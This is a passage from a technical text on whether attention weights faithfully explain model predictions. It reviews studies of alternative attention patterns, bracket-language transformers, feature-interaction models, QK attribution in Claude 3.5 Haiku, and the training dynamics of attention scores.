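| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |

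The IMDB row contains the best evidence for each side. The alternative model was as accurate as the original even though its weights diverged from the original weights by an average of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the task does not need the original pattern. But the original weights were far more useful to the simpler model than the alternative weights, which were worse for it than no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that, in ordinary training, attention does learn something real about which words matter.

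The simpler model can't show whether the alternative weights picked out information used by the model that produced them. A recurrent network can carry information about "brilliant" into the hidden state at a neighbouring "and", so a model that attends to "and" may still be using "brilliant". Because the simpler model has no access to that hidden state, the weight on "and" is useless to it. The fourth test does show that the original maps are better guides to informative words, which most readers of a heat map want to identify.

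The diabetes row shows that attention weights can change only so much before performance suffers. An alternative with a divergence of 0.41 matched the original F1 score of 0.775, but at a divergence of 0.65 the score fell below that of equal weights. The anaemia row looks odd because the alternative weights guided the simpler model as well as the original ones did. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that a few telltale words in the positive examples kept the alternative closer to the original, but its divergence of 0.58 is not much lower than on the other tasks.

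These medical tasks also help to separate how common a pattern is from whether the task requires it. Patients with diabetes make up about 17% of the training data for their task, while patients with chronic anaemia, the positive class in the anaemia task, make up 64%. In both tasks, the researchers expected attention weights to be hard to replace where a few words carry the evidence. A pattern can be hard to replace even when its class is a minority, and easy to replace even when its class is the majority, so attention that concentrates on something common does not show that the task requires it.

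The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist for some tasks and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". But they thought that Jain and Wallace, by searching separately for each text, had exaggerated how easily the weights can change. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) also took a middle position, urging extreme caution but noting that weights can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong parts of its data.

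### The same freedom in transformers

All of these results come from small classifiers, most of them recurrent, and date from before transformers dominated the field. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that the attention weights of a transformer head can also vary without changing the head's output, which follows directly from the attention formula. They call a head's weights identifiable if they can be uniquely determined from its output.

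Suppose we add a small amount $\delta_j$ to the weight at each position $j$. The output stays the same, and the new weights still sum to 1, if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0.$$

If the value vectors have $d_v$ components, this gives $d_v + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions are free. The three-word example, where each "vector" is a single number, has one such direction, which takes two units of weight from the second word and gives one each to the first and third. BERT's heads use 64 components, so for a text of 128 tokens, each set of weights can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output or anything the model computes afterwards. Softmax weights are always positive, and a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

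How large the step can be depends on how concentrated the weights are, because a position can't give up more weight than it has. If one position holds nearly all the weight, most of the free directions allow only tiny steps, and in the extreme case there may be no alternative pattern. Jain and Wallace found that concentration offered little protection against alternatives, but they required only the final prediction to stay the same, to within 0.01, whereas Brunner and colleagues hold all 64 numbers of a head's output fixed.

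Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and grow less alike as texts get longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaks strongly on the separator token but effective attention does not, which agrees with the evidence that separators receive much weight and contribute little. Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they don't make a heat map easier to read.

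*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this argument ignores how a head computes its weights from queries and keys. If the keys stay fixed, a query with $d_k$ components can produce only a limited range of scores, and many of the alternatives may lie outside it. The paper finds that identifiability depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to weights set by hand. Either way, the argument concerns one trained model and doesn't establish what weights a second transformer would learn for the same task.

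### Balanced brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this question using a task simple enough to analyse completely. Their transformers learn Dyck languages, which are sets of strings of balanced brackets. The string "[()]" is valid, but "([)]" is not, because the round bracket closes while the square bracket inside it is still open. The model reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. After "[()", the only valid closing bracket is "]".

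To get this right, a model has to identify the last unmatched opening bracket. A programmer would use a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket arrives, so that the top bracket is always the next one to close. One would expect each position in the model to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had observed such stack-like patterns in trained models, and others had proved that a transformer could solve the task this way.

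Wen and colleagues asked what attention patterns a two-layer transformer must have if it predicts perfectly on bracket strings of any length. They assumed that the first layer represents each bracket only by its type and its depth, the number of brackets open at that point. The second layer then has to find the last unmatched bracket.

Their argument starts from the fact that inserting a matched pair such as "()" earlier in the string doesn't change which bracket must close next. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket and still has something open. Let $u$ be the sum of weighted value vectors that the second layer computes at the end of this string, leaving out softmax's division by the total. If each inserted pair adds a vector $w$, then after $m$ pairs the sum is

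$$u + m\,w.$$

The layer then rescales this sum to a fixed length, so only its direction matters. If $w$ is not zero, that direction approaches the direction of $w$ as the number of pairs grows. For example, a leftover of length 0.01 per pair adds up to 10 after 1,000 pairs, ten times the length of a useful signal of length 1. Because the information about the unmatched bracket is in $u$, two strings that need different closing brackets would end up with the same prediction. A model that is right at every length must therefore have $w = 0$, which means that the two brackets of a matched pair cancel exactly.

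For them to cancel, their value vectors must point in opposite directions (apart from a component that the rescaling step removes), and their weighted lengths must be equal. Writing $s$ for the attention score from the final bracket $q$, this means

$$e^{s(q,\,\text{open})}\,\lVert v_{\text{open}} \rVert = e^{s(q,\,\text{close})}\,\lVert v_{\text{close}} \rVert,$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$s(q, \text{open}) - s(q, \text{close}) = \ln \frac{\lVert v_{\text{close}} \rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{open}} \rVert}.$$

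The right-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so the gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket the model has just read. This is the balance condition. Wen and colleagues also proved a converse, that if the condition holds and the first layer represents the brackets distinctly enough, one can choose the rest of the network so that the model predicts perfectly. For models that are only nearly perfect on strings of limited length, they proved a looser version, in which the leftover from a pair must shrink as the strings get longer.

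The balance condition restricts how a bracket's score compares with its partner's. It doesn't require the last unmatched bracket to receive more weight than any other bracket. Equal weights satisfy the condition because every gap between scores is then zero.

A model can solve the task with equal attention weights because other parts of the network can do the selecting. In the first layer, the network takes an even average over everything read so far and uses a special start token to recover the depth, which is the number of brackets opened minus the number closed. In the second layer, each matched pair cancels because its brackets have equal weights and opposite value vectors, so after "[()" only the vector for "[" is left. In longer strings, several unmatched brackets remain, each with its own direction for its type and depth, and the layers after attention pick out the deepest one. Wen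 and colleagues trained models with attention fixed at equal weights, and these models were more than 99% accurate, even though their attention heat maps would be a single flat colour.

Ordinary training might still tend to produce the stack-like solution. To test this, the researchers trained small two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and at most four open at a time. All the models predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy. Their attention patterns varied with the random starting point, the learning rate and how the model represented position, and most were not stack-like.

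The researchers measured the difference between two attention patterns as the sum of squared differences between their weights on the same string. Across 40 random starting points, the average was 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it. Random weights would give 2.85, so equally accurate models had attention patterns that differed almost as much as random ones. When the researchers fixed the first layer to the minimal form their theory assumes, the figure dropped to 0.24, which shows that a model's design can greatly limit how much its attention patterns vary, even when the task allows many.

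In a further experiment with three layers, the average difference between models in the third layer was about 24 on strings of 19 brackets, compared with 3.33 for random weights. For the difference to be this large, the models must concentrate their weights on different positions, because two rows of nearly even weights are nearly the same. Each model's heat map would look as if the model had found the important brackets, but the maps would highlight different ones.

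These are tiny models of an artificial language. Wen and colleagues point out that larger transformers can represent all the same solutions, so in theory size doesn't remove the freedom to use different attention patterns. But their results don't show which solutions training finds in a large language model, and readable patterns could still emerge there. Bastings and Filippova observed that translation models do much worse with equal attention weights, so some tasks and designs evidently constrain attention far more than others.

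### Training for balance

The bracket models did much less well on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, around 16 times as long as any they had trained on. If unbalanced pairs are to blame, training for balance should help. Wen and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective. It takes a string $x$, puts a block $p$ of balanced brackets in front of it, and compares the model's outputs $f$ on $x$ with and without the block:

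$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\, \lVert f(x \mid p\,x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

The correct predictions for $x$ are the same in both cases, because everything in the block is already closed. The penalty applies to outputs and does not involve attention weights, unlike some penalties researchers have tried. It still made the models more balanced, and their accuracy on the long strings improved.

Among models trained without the penalty, those with less balance tended to be less accurate on long strings. This link disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment on strings that may end with brackets still open, although the penalty still improved accuracy considerably. Balance therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do on long strings, even if training for it helps.

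Whether another attention pattern would work equally well also depends on the inputs. The models' different patterns seemed interchangeable on strings of familiar length, where every model was at least 97% accurate, but they were not interchangeable on longer strings. The theory links success on longer strings to a property that a reader looking for a stack would not have checked.

### Replaceable but in use

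If many attention patterns solve a task, we can infer little from a model's success about which pattern it has. Finding a certain pattern also gives us little reason to think the task required it. For the Gates map, this undermines the claim that the classifier would have been wrong if it had attended to other words.

A model may still depend on its own attention pattern even if a different pattern could solve the task. For example, a bracket model might always give a closing bracket twice the weight of its partner, say 0.2 and 0.1. For the pair to cancel, the closing bracket's value vector must be half as long and point the other way, so that the contributions are $0.1v$ and $-0.1v$. If both brackets instead get a weight of 0.15, the pair leaves $0.15v - 0.075v = 0.075v$, and with enough pairs the predictions fail. Another model can solve the task with equal weights, but this one can't,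 because its value vectors developed together with its unequal weights.

Jain and Wallace's experiments bear on these two claims differently. Their search for alternatives shows that at least one other set of weights gives the same prediction. Shuffling shows how most rearrangements of the weights affect the model's predictions, which is closer to a test of whether the model uses the pattern. Shuffling hardly mattered for the review with "waste" but mattered a great deal for predictions about patients with diabetes. Serrano and Smith's removal tests are also closer to a test of whether the model uses the pattern.

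The choice of test can reverse the answer. Disabling heads without retraining shows how much a finished model depends on them. Wen and colleagues recount that when Kovaleva and colleagues did this to BERT, the most important head in a layer usually had no readable pattern. Voita and colleagues instead let the network adapt while they removed heads, which shows how hard the heads are to replace, and most of the heads that survived had recognisable functions.

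Patterns that look meaningful can also have little to do with the task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy sequences of brackets, which it did with more than 90% accuracy. Its attention went to closing brackets, which is easy to describe but doesn't help the model copy an opening bracket. The model could copy without this pattern because a transformer also passes each token's vector around the attention layer and adds it back afterwards. The heat map alone can't show whether the model depends on the closing brackets. To find out, one would have to change the model's attention weights and see whether it still copies correctly.

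## Which feature interactions an attention weight reflects

If changing a head's attention weights disrupts a model's predictions, the model depends on those weights, but we still don't know what information it uses from the heavily weighted position. The third premise is that the model uses the features a reader sees there and combines them with other features in the input.

*Attentional Factorization Machines* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2017) illustrates feature interactions with incomes. Junior bankers earn less than junior engineers, but senior bankers earn more than senior engineers. Suppose the four incomes, in that order, are 40, 50, 100 and 80 thousand. Seniority then adds 60 thousand for bankers and 30 thousand for engineers, and the difference of 30 thousand is the interaction. A model that adds one number for occupation and another for seniority can't reproduce these incomes.

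The premise seems safest in models for tabular data, where each position represents a known field such as "gender" or "film genre".

### Attention over pairs of features

A factorization machine is a model that makes predictions from pairs of features. It learns a vector $e_i$ for every feature and estimates the effect of a pair from the two vectors. All pairs count equally, which Xiao and colleagues considered a weakness because pairs with an irrelevant feature add noise. They therefore gave each pair an attention weight:

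$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i + \sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\, r_{ij}, \qquad r_{ij} = p \cdot (e_i \odot e_j).$$

The sums run over the features present in the example, and each $w_i$ is the separate effect of one feature. $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component, and $p$ is a learned vector, so $r_{ij}$ is a single number, the pair's interaction score. A small network computes a second number for each pair from $e_i \odot e_j$, and softmax turns these second numbers into weights that sum to 1 over all pairs in the example.

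Each weight belongs to exactly one pair of features, so it is clear which interaction it refers to. Xiao and colleagues also claimed that the weight can be read as the importance of that interaction for the prediction. Their own results allow a check. They used records of people applying tags to films, in which every example has three pairs. These are the figures for one of them:

| Pair | Weight | Interaction score | Contribution |
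|---|---|---|---|
| User and film | 0.34 | −1.81 | −0.62 |
| User and tag | 0.27 | −2.65 | −0.72 |
| Film and tag | 0.38 | 4.55 | 1.73 |

The correct output was 1. The model predicted 0.39, compared with 0.03 when all three weights were equal. The film and tag pair has both the largest weight and the largest contribution. But the user and film pair has more weight than the user and tag pair and contributes less, and both lower the prediction. Across the three examples Xiao and colleagues printed, the weights range only from 0.20 to 0.42, while the interaction scores range from −2.65 to 4.68. Most of the difference between contributions therefore comes from the interaction scores, which a map of the weights would leave out.

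The weights improved predictions on these data by about 3% when Xiao and colleagues trained them after the rest of the model. But the benefit is not reliable. In a later comparison in *AutoInt* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2018), the model with attention did slightly worse than a plain factorization machine on two of four datasets.

If each pair of features had its own adjustable weight, training could not set the weights of pairs that never occur in the training data. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a network that computes weights from the feature vectors. Their film data contain 90,445 features, which form about 4 billion pairs. The roughly 2 million examples have three pairs each, so at most 0.15% of the pairs occur. The network can still produce a weight for any of the others, including pairs that could never occur, such as two different users.

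The attention weight for a feature pair that never occurs in the training data is an extrapolation from other pairs. It may be a good one, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything from examples of that pair. A pair that occurs in 10,000 training examples and a pair that occurs in none could have the same weight, and they would then have the same colour on a heat map.

### Attention between fields

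AutoInt, the model that Song and colleagues designed, predicts whether someone will click on an advertisement or like a film. It uses self-attention, as transformers do, with one position per field. For each field $m$, the model joins the outputs of its heads into $o_m$, adds a transformed copy of the field's own vector, and replaces negative components with zero:

$$e'_m = \mathrm{ReLU}(o_m + W_R\, e_m).$$

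Song and colleagues used three such layers with two heads each. A final step combines the vectors of all fields into a probability.

Song and colleagues presented heat maps of attention weights as evidence that the model explains its recommendations. In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.89 that a user would like a film, and they concluded from the weights that it had identified a meaningful combination of a man aged 18 to 24 and an action thriller. They argued that young men are very likely to prefer such films, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. They also averaged the weights over the whole dataset and singled out gender with genre, age with genre, request time with release date, and gender with age and genre, which they described as explainable rules for recommending films.

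Each cell in the heat map represents a pair of fields, so bright cells for gender and age, gender and genre, and age and genre are equally compatible with one three-way interaction and with three separate two-way interactions. The field names are also exact only in the first layer. Song and colleagues explain that AutoInt builds complex combinations because a field's vector can already contain its interaction with another field when it enters the next layer. The position labelled "gender" in the second layer may therefore also contain gender's interactions with other fields.

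A large weight also doesn't guarantee an interaction. If the weights were the same for every user and film, attention would only add the fields' value vectors, and any interaction would have to come from other parts of the network. In the extreme case, all the value vectors are zero, and each field reaches the final step only through the copy of its own vector. Replacing negative components with zero loses no information if the copy also contains each component with its sign reversed. The model can then add up one number per field, with no interactions, while its queries and keys produce any heat map.

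Training is very unlikely to produce this extreme case. Performance rose sharply when Song and colleagues added the first attention layer, so the trained model probably uses interactions, but the heat map alone isn't enough to identify which ones.

### Why transformers can't simply add up words

In text, the difficulty is almost the reverse, because attention makes every word interact with every other. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) that transformers cannot represent an additive model, which gives each token its own number and outputs the sum of these numbers plus a constant.

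The proof uses texts that repeat a single token. Suppose "perfect" is worth 1.5 and the constant is zero. An additive model must output 1.5 for "perfect", 3.0 for "perfect perfect", 4.5 for three repetitions, and so on. In a transformer, all the repetitions have the same value vector $v$, and the weights sum to 1, so the output of a head is

$$\sum_j a_j\, v = v$$

however long the text is. The rest of the network receives the same input each time and must give the same answer. Applying the argument layer by layer extends it to deeper transformers. The only exceptions are trivial models whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

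The proof assumes that texts vary in length and that the transformer has no information about position. With that information, a network could in principle detect the length and undo the averaging, but Leemann and colleagues argue that no network of reasonable size could learn to do this. They tested the claim on BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and GPT-2, all with their usual position information. The training texts used ten words, each with a fixed score, and the scores in a text added up to the log odds of a positive label. After training, the models' output stayed almost constant as the number of repetitions of "perfect" changed, whereas a simple network without attention learned the additive rule well.

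This result doesn't apply to AutoInt because its number of fields is fixed. For text models, the result means that a word's effect depends on the words around it even if the model has learned nothing about how they relate, because adding a word reduces the weight on all the others.

One number per word therefore can't describe what the word does. Leemann and colleagues propose two, a value $v$ and an importance $s$, which together give the log odds of a text:

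$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

Suppose "the" has a value of 1, "awful" has a value of −4, and the importance scores give "awful" nine times the weight of "the". Alone, the words produce outputs of 1 and −4. Together they produce $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, not their sum of −3. "The" adds 1 on its own but only 0.5 beside "awful". Leemann and colleagues found this kind of pattern in a real film review, where "the" had a positive value and very low importance.

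The two-number description was tested by removing up to ten words from a text and predicting how the model's output would change. Its error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's. An attention weight is closest to the importance score. The weight depends on the other words present, so it isn't a fixed property of the word. The description still treats words separately and leaves out the meaning of phrases. To find out why "software" and "architect" might matter together, we need to examine what makes up the score.

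### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The vector at a position in a language model represents many features. The vector at "Sally" might represent that the token is a first name, follows a title, and names an aunt. Researchers can estimate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. They then label each direction by looking at the texts in which it is active.

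Suppose the query position has features $f$ with strengths $\alpha_f$ and directions $d_f$, and the key position has features $g$ with strengths $\beta_g$ and directions $d_g$. The query and key are linear transformations of these vectors, so we can multiply out the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sum_f \sum_g \alpha_f\, \beta_g\, \frac{(W_Q d_f)\cdot(W_K d_g)}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

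The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the query features when the key features are fixed, and vice versa. It is therefore a sum with one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus, in practice, terms for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call this decomposition QK attribution and apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their company, Anthropic.

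A score of 2.5 might come from a single pair of features, or from one pair that adds 1.5 and an unrelated pair that adds 1.0. It might also come from a pair that adds 4 and another that subtracts 1.5. The heat map would be identical in all three cases.

Many models also add constant vectors, or biases, to their queries and keys. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, write out what happens to the dot product:

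$$q_i \cdot k_j = W_Q x_i \cdot W_K x_j + W_Q x_i \cdot b_K + b_Q \cdot W_K x_j + b_Q \cdot b_K.$$

The terms that don't involve $x_j$ add the same amount to the score at every key position, so softmax cancels them. The term $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$ remains. It depends only on the key, so it draws attention to certain features regardless of the query. A heat map would show this as a link between two words, even though only the key word causes it.

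The sum explains the score at a position but not its weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions. If one position has a score of 2.5 and nine others have 0, the first gets a weight of 0.58. If one of the nine also rises to 2.5, the first position's weight falls to 0.38, although its own feature pairs have not changed. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method calculates the terms at every position but cannot yet automatically identify which competing terms matter.

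Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, deal with competition by subtracting the average score at the other positions:

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \neq j} s_{im}.$$

This relative score is positive whenever position $j$ has more than an even share of the weight. It can also be split into a sum, so it shows which features set the position apart from the average competitor, but it doesn't identify which position had the second-largest weight.

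### Aunt Sally and the right answer

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and then breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". An earlier analysis had found only that information passed directly from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which is roughly what a heat map would show. Kamath and colleagues didn't find this useful, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

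QK attribution showed two kinds of match in the relevant heads, one for any name and one specifically for the name of an aunt or uncle. The second was possible because other heads had earlier attended from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt" and added the information that "Sally" was an aunt's name.

To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in between 3% and 10% of the model's attention heads. They changed these features only where the heads calculate their scores, so the content available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change many heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

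The separate matches were even clearer when "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally". The model predicted "Sue" the second time the text reached "Aunt Mary". The "Mary" feature at the query matched a "token after Mary" feature at the key, and features for an aunt's or uncle's name independently matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt's name, contributed little. The query bias also raised the scores of names in general. A single attention weight on "Sue" therefore reflects at least three influences, and Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

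In another example, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered B. The head attended heavily to option B, mainly because a feature at the key meaning "correct answer" matched features at the query for a multiple-choice answer about to come. Here too, the query bias added a general tendency to attend to correct answers. The model had already judged 1945 to be correct, and the head used that judgement. A reader who saw only the attention weight might instead infer that the head was comparing the date with the question.

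Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features at option B and added them to A or C, which changed the model's answer. This supports their account of how the heads select an option. They could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the autoencoder's errors obscured the earlier steps.

Sometimes the visible words correspond to the features that interact. When Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, some heads matched "yellow" at the query with "banana" at the key. But the same pair lowered the attention score in another group of heads, which attended to "banana" when the question said "red". Weakening one "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one at the query moved attention from the first group of heads to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A heavy weight on "banana" can therefore mean that the colour fits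 or that it doesn't, depending on the head.

### Singular vectors

QK attribution is only as good as the features the autoencoder finds. Another approach looks for the relevant directions in the head itself. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength. Applied to the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, this singular value decomposition turns the score (apart from biases and scaling) into

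$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j),$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the singular vectors and $\sigma_k$ is their strength. (Here $v_k$ is not a value vector.) A term is large only if the query contains a lot of $u_k$ and the key a lot of $v_k$.

This helps with interpretation only if the singular vectors correspond to features. Franco and colleagues first tested this in a small model whose features they could observe directly. They trained its attention head to respond to chosen pairs of features, and the singular vectors aligned with those features. They also proved that this alignment must occur under certain conditions, mainly that features overlap little.

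Franco and colleagues examined attention heads already known to help Pythia-160M, a small language model, complete a sentence with the correct name. One to four singular vectors typically accounted for the relative score. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors, the score no longer split into a few large terms. This suggests that a single attention weight may often reflect only a few interactions, even if the head can respond to many more.

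However, the measure can overstate how concentrated the terms are. It counts the fewest terms whose sum reaches the total, so if the terms are 5, 3 and −4, which total 4, it counts only one, although all three are large. The terms were also less concentrated in some heads than in others. Franco and colleagues did not check directly that the singular vectors in Pythia represent features.

Ahmad and colleagues used the same decomposition to look for several functions within one head. They gave each singular direction a learned number between 0 and 1 that controlled how much of that direction the model kept. Training favoured keeping few directions while staying close to the model's original predictions. Even heads that earlier researchers had given a single label, such as "name mover", contained several overlapping functions along different directions. Ahmad and colleagues note that some directions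 remain hard to interpret.

### One head with three behaviours

Researchers usually identify a head's role by studying it on one task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows what a head does across a wide range of texts, and applies it to the same Claude model. One of the heads was already known to help measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one.

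Luger and colleagues found that this head also has two unrelated behaviours. The model splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also connects the parts of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. The same attention weight in the same head can thus reflect different interactions in different texts.

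In the attributions for year numbers, a feature for the token "1" at the key matched a feature for the three-digit ending at the query, which suggests a rule that should work for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues changed only the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit, and they do not explain it in the paper. Knowing which features interact in one example is therefore not enough to predict how the head will behave on another.

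The head that selects multiple-choice answers had its strongest attention in texts that were not multiple-choice questions. Different features were active in a dialogue or a sentiment classification task, but they followed a similar pattern, in which a feature marking some content as relevant matched a feature for being about to use that content. Many of the key features are almost unrelated in the model's ordinary vectors, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

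Luger and colleagues guess that this is a single, more general behaviour, but they are not certain because they lack a precise description to test. The explanation from 2025 was correct for the question about the war but too narrow for the head as a whole. Even the broader description may be incomplete, because Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time. Their method would not reveal a head that implements the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score.

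### The odd one out

Another head in the model attends mostly between places and people, and it links things that don't belong together. In a sentence that Luger and colleagues wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

A further test used 185 generated sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country when one was actually foreign. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's queries and keys explain this result. In the model's ordinary vectors, countries and their own cities have an average similarity of 0.17. After the head's transformations, the average is −0.47, compared with about 0 for cities elsewhere. The country's own cities therefore get lower scores,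 which leaves the foreign city with the highest.

Outside these sentences, the head was harder to understand. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. In the QK attribution, the strongest match was between an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the Zambian features at "a".

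When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. These results fit the idea that the head suppresses matches between related places. But the median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, much higher than Zambia's but still far below Ivory Coast's. Being a different country evidently explains only part of the original weight, so Luger and colleagues describe the mechanism as one part of what the head does.

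An attention weight on a frequent token can reflect a rare feature. In this text, the head is responding to information about Zambia, but a heat map would show heavy attention on "a", one of the most frequent words in English. We might mistake this for an attention sink or a learned preference for common words. Luger and colleagues found something similar in a poem, where a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The line break carried a feature for the sound at the end of the previous line, so the head was matching rhymes.

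The heat map for Bill Gates shows even less about which words interact. Its classifier uses the same query for every biography, so the attention score at "architect" depends only on the hidden state at that word, and no query represents "software". If the network combined the two words, it may have done so before attention, as it read the text. To test whether they interact, one could run the classifier on four versions of the biography: with both words, with each word alone, and with neither. The words interact if adding "software" changes the classifier's score for "software engineer" by a different amount when "architect" is present than when it is absent.

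## Why training gathers attention on frequent patterns

Training gives the features in an attention score their influence. The fourth premise is that attention gathered on a pattern because the pattern is useful, not merely because it is frequent. We can test this by working out how one training step changes an attention score, and then how the changes add up over many steps.

### One training step

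Gradient descent changes every adjustable number in a network a little in the direction that lowers the loss $L$. Changing the attention score at one position affects all the weights for that query, because they have to sum to 1. The derivative of softmax is

$$\frac{\partial a_{im}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{im}\,(\mathbf{1}_{m=j} - a_{ij}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{m=j}$ is 1 if $m$ and $j$ are the same position and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the value vectors and adding up gives the effect on the head's output:

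$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \sum_m a_{im}\,(\mathbf{1}_{m=j} - a_{ij})\,v_m = a_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i).$$

The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot(v_j - o_i).$$

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so the score at position $j$ rises if moving the output towards $v_j$ would lower the loss, and falls if it would raise the loss.

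Suppose we measure the benefit of each value vector by how far it points in the direction that lowers the loss. Four positions have benefits of 2, 0, 0 and 0 and equal weights of 0.25, so the output has a benefit of 0.5. The push on the first score is $0.25 \times (2 - 0.5) = 0.375$, and the push on each of the others is $0.25 \times (0 - 0.5) = -0.125$. If the first position had a weight of 0.01, the push on its score would be about 0.02, roughly a nineteenth as strong. The push would also be about 0.02 at a weight of 0.99, because the output would then be almost the same as the first value vector. A useful position that starts with little weight therefore gains attention slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again once it has nearly all the weight.

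Training adjusts a position's attention score according to the position's benefit relative to the current output. If most value vectors push the output in a harmful direction, a position with a value vector near zero does less harm than average, so its score rises. Training could therefore produce an attention sink, such as BERT's separator token, which would collect weight from all the texts in which a head has nothing useful to add. Attention would then concentrate on a frequent token because the token's content has almost no effect on the output.

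### Where frequency comes in

All texts share the same query and key matrices, so each training example changes the scores in other texts with similar features. For a given pair of query and key features, the average growth of the score per step is roughly

$$\text{growth} \approx \eta \times p \times b,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ is the share of training examples that contain the pair, and $b$ is the average push when it occurs. A pattern present in 50% of examples with an average push of 0.02 grows as fast as one present in 1% of examples with an average push of 1. The rare pattern is fifty times as useful where it occurs, but this difference would not be visible in the attention weights.

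Training on average loss multiplies a pattern's usefulness by its frequency, so a pattern that doesn't help on average gains no attention systematically, however common it is. The premise is right that frequency alone isn't enough, but wrong to present usefulness and frequency as rival explanations.

We can write out the contribution of every training example exactly for a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply a result from the 1960s to modern networks. Each step of gradient descent adds a term to the layer's matrix, so after training, the output for a new input $x$ is

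$$W x = W_0\, x + \sum_t (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t.$$

Here $W_0$ is the matrix before training, $x_t$ is the layer's input for training example $t$, and $e_t$ is the error signal, which points in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that example. The sum has the form of attention without softmax, with the new input as the query, the training inputs as the keys, and the error signals as the values. An example that appears many times contributes many terms, but its later terms are usually smaller because the error shrinks as the network learns to predict it.

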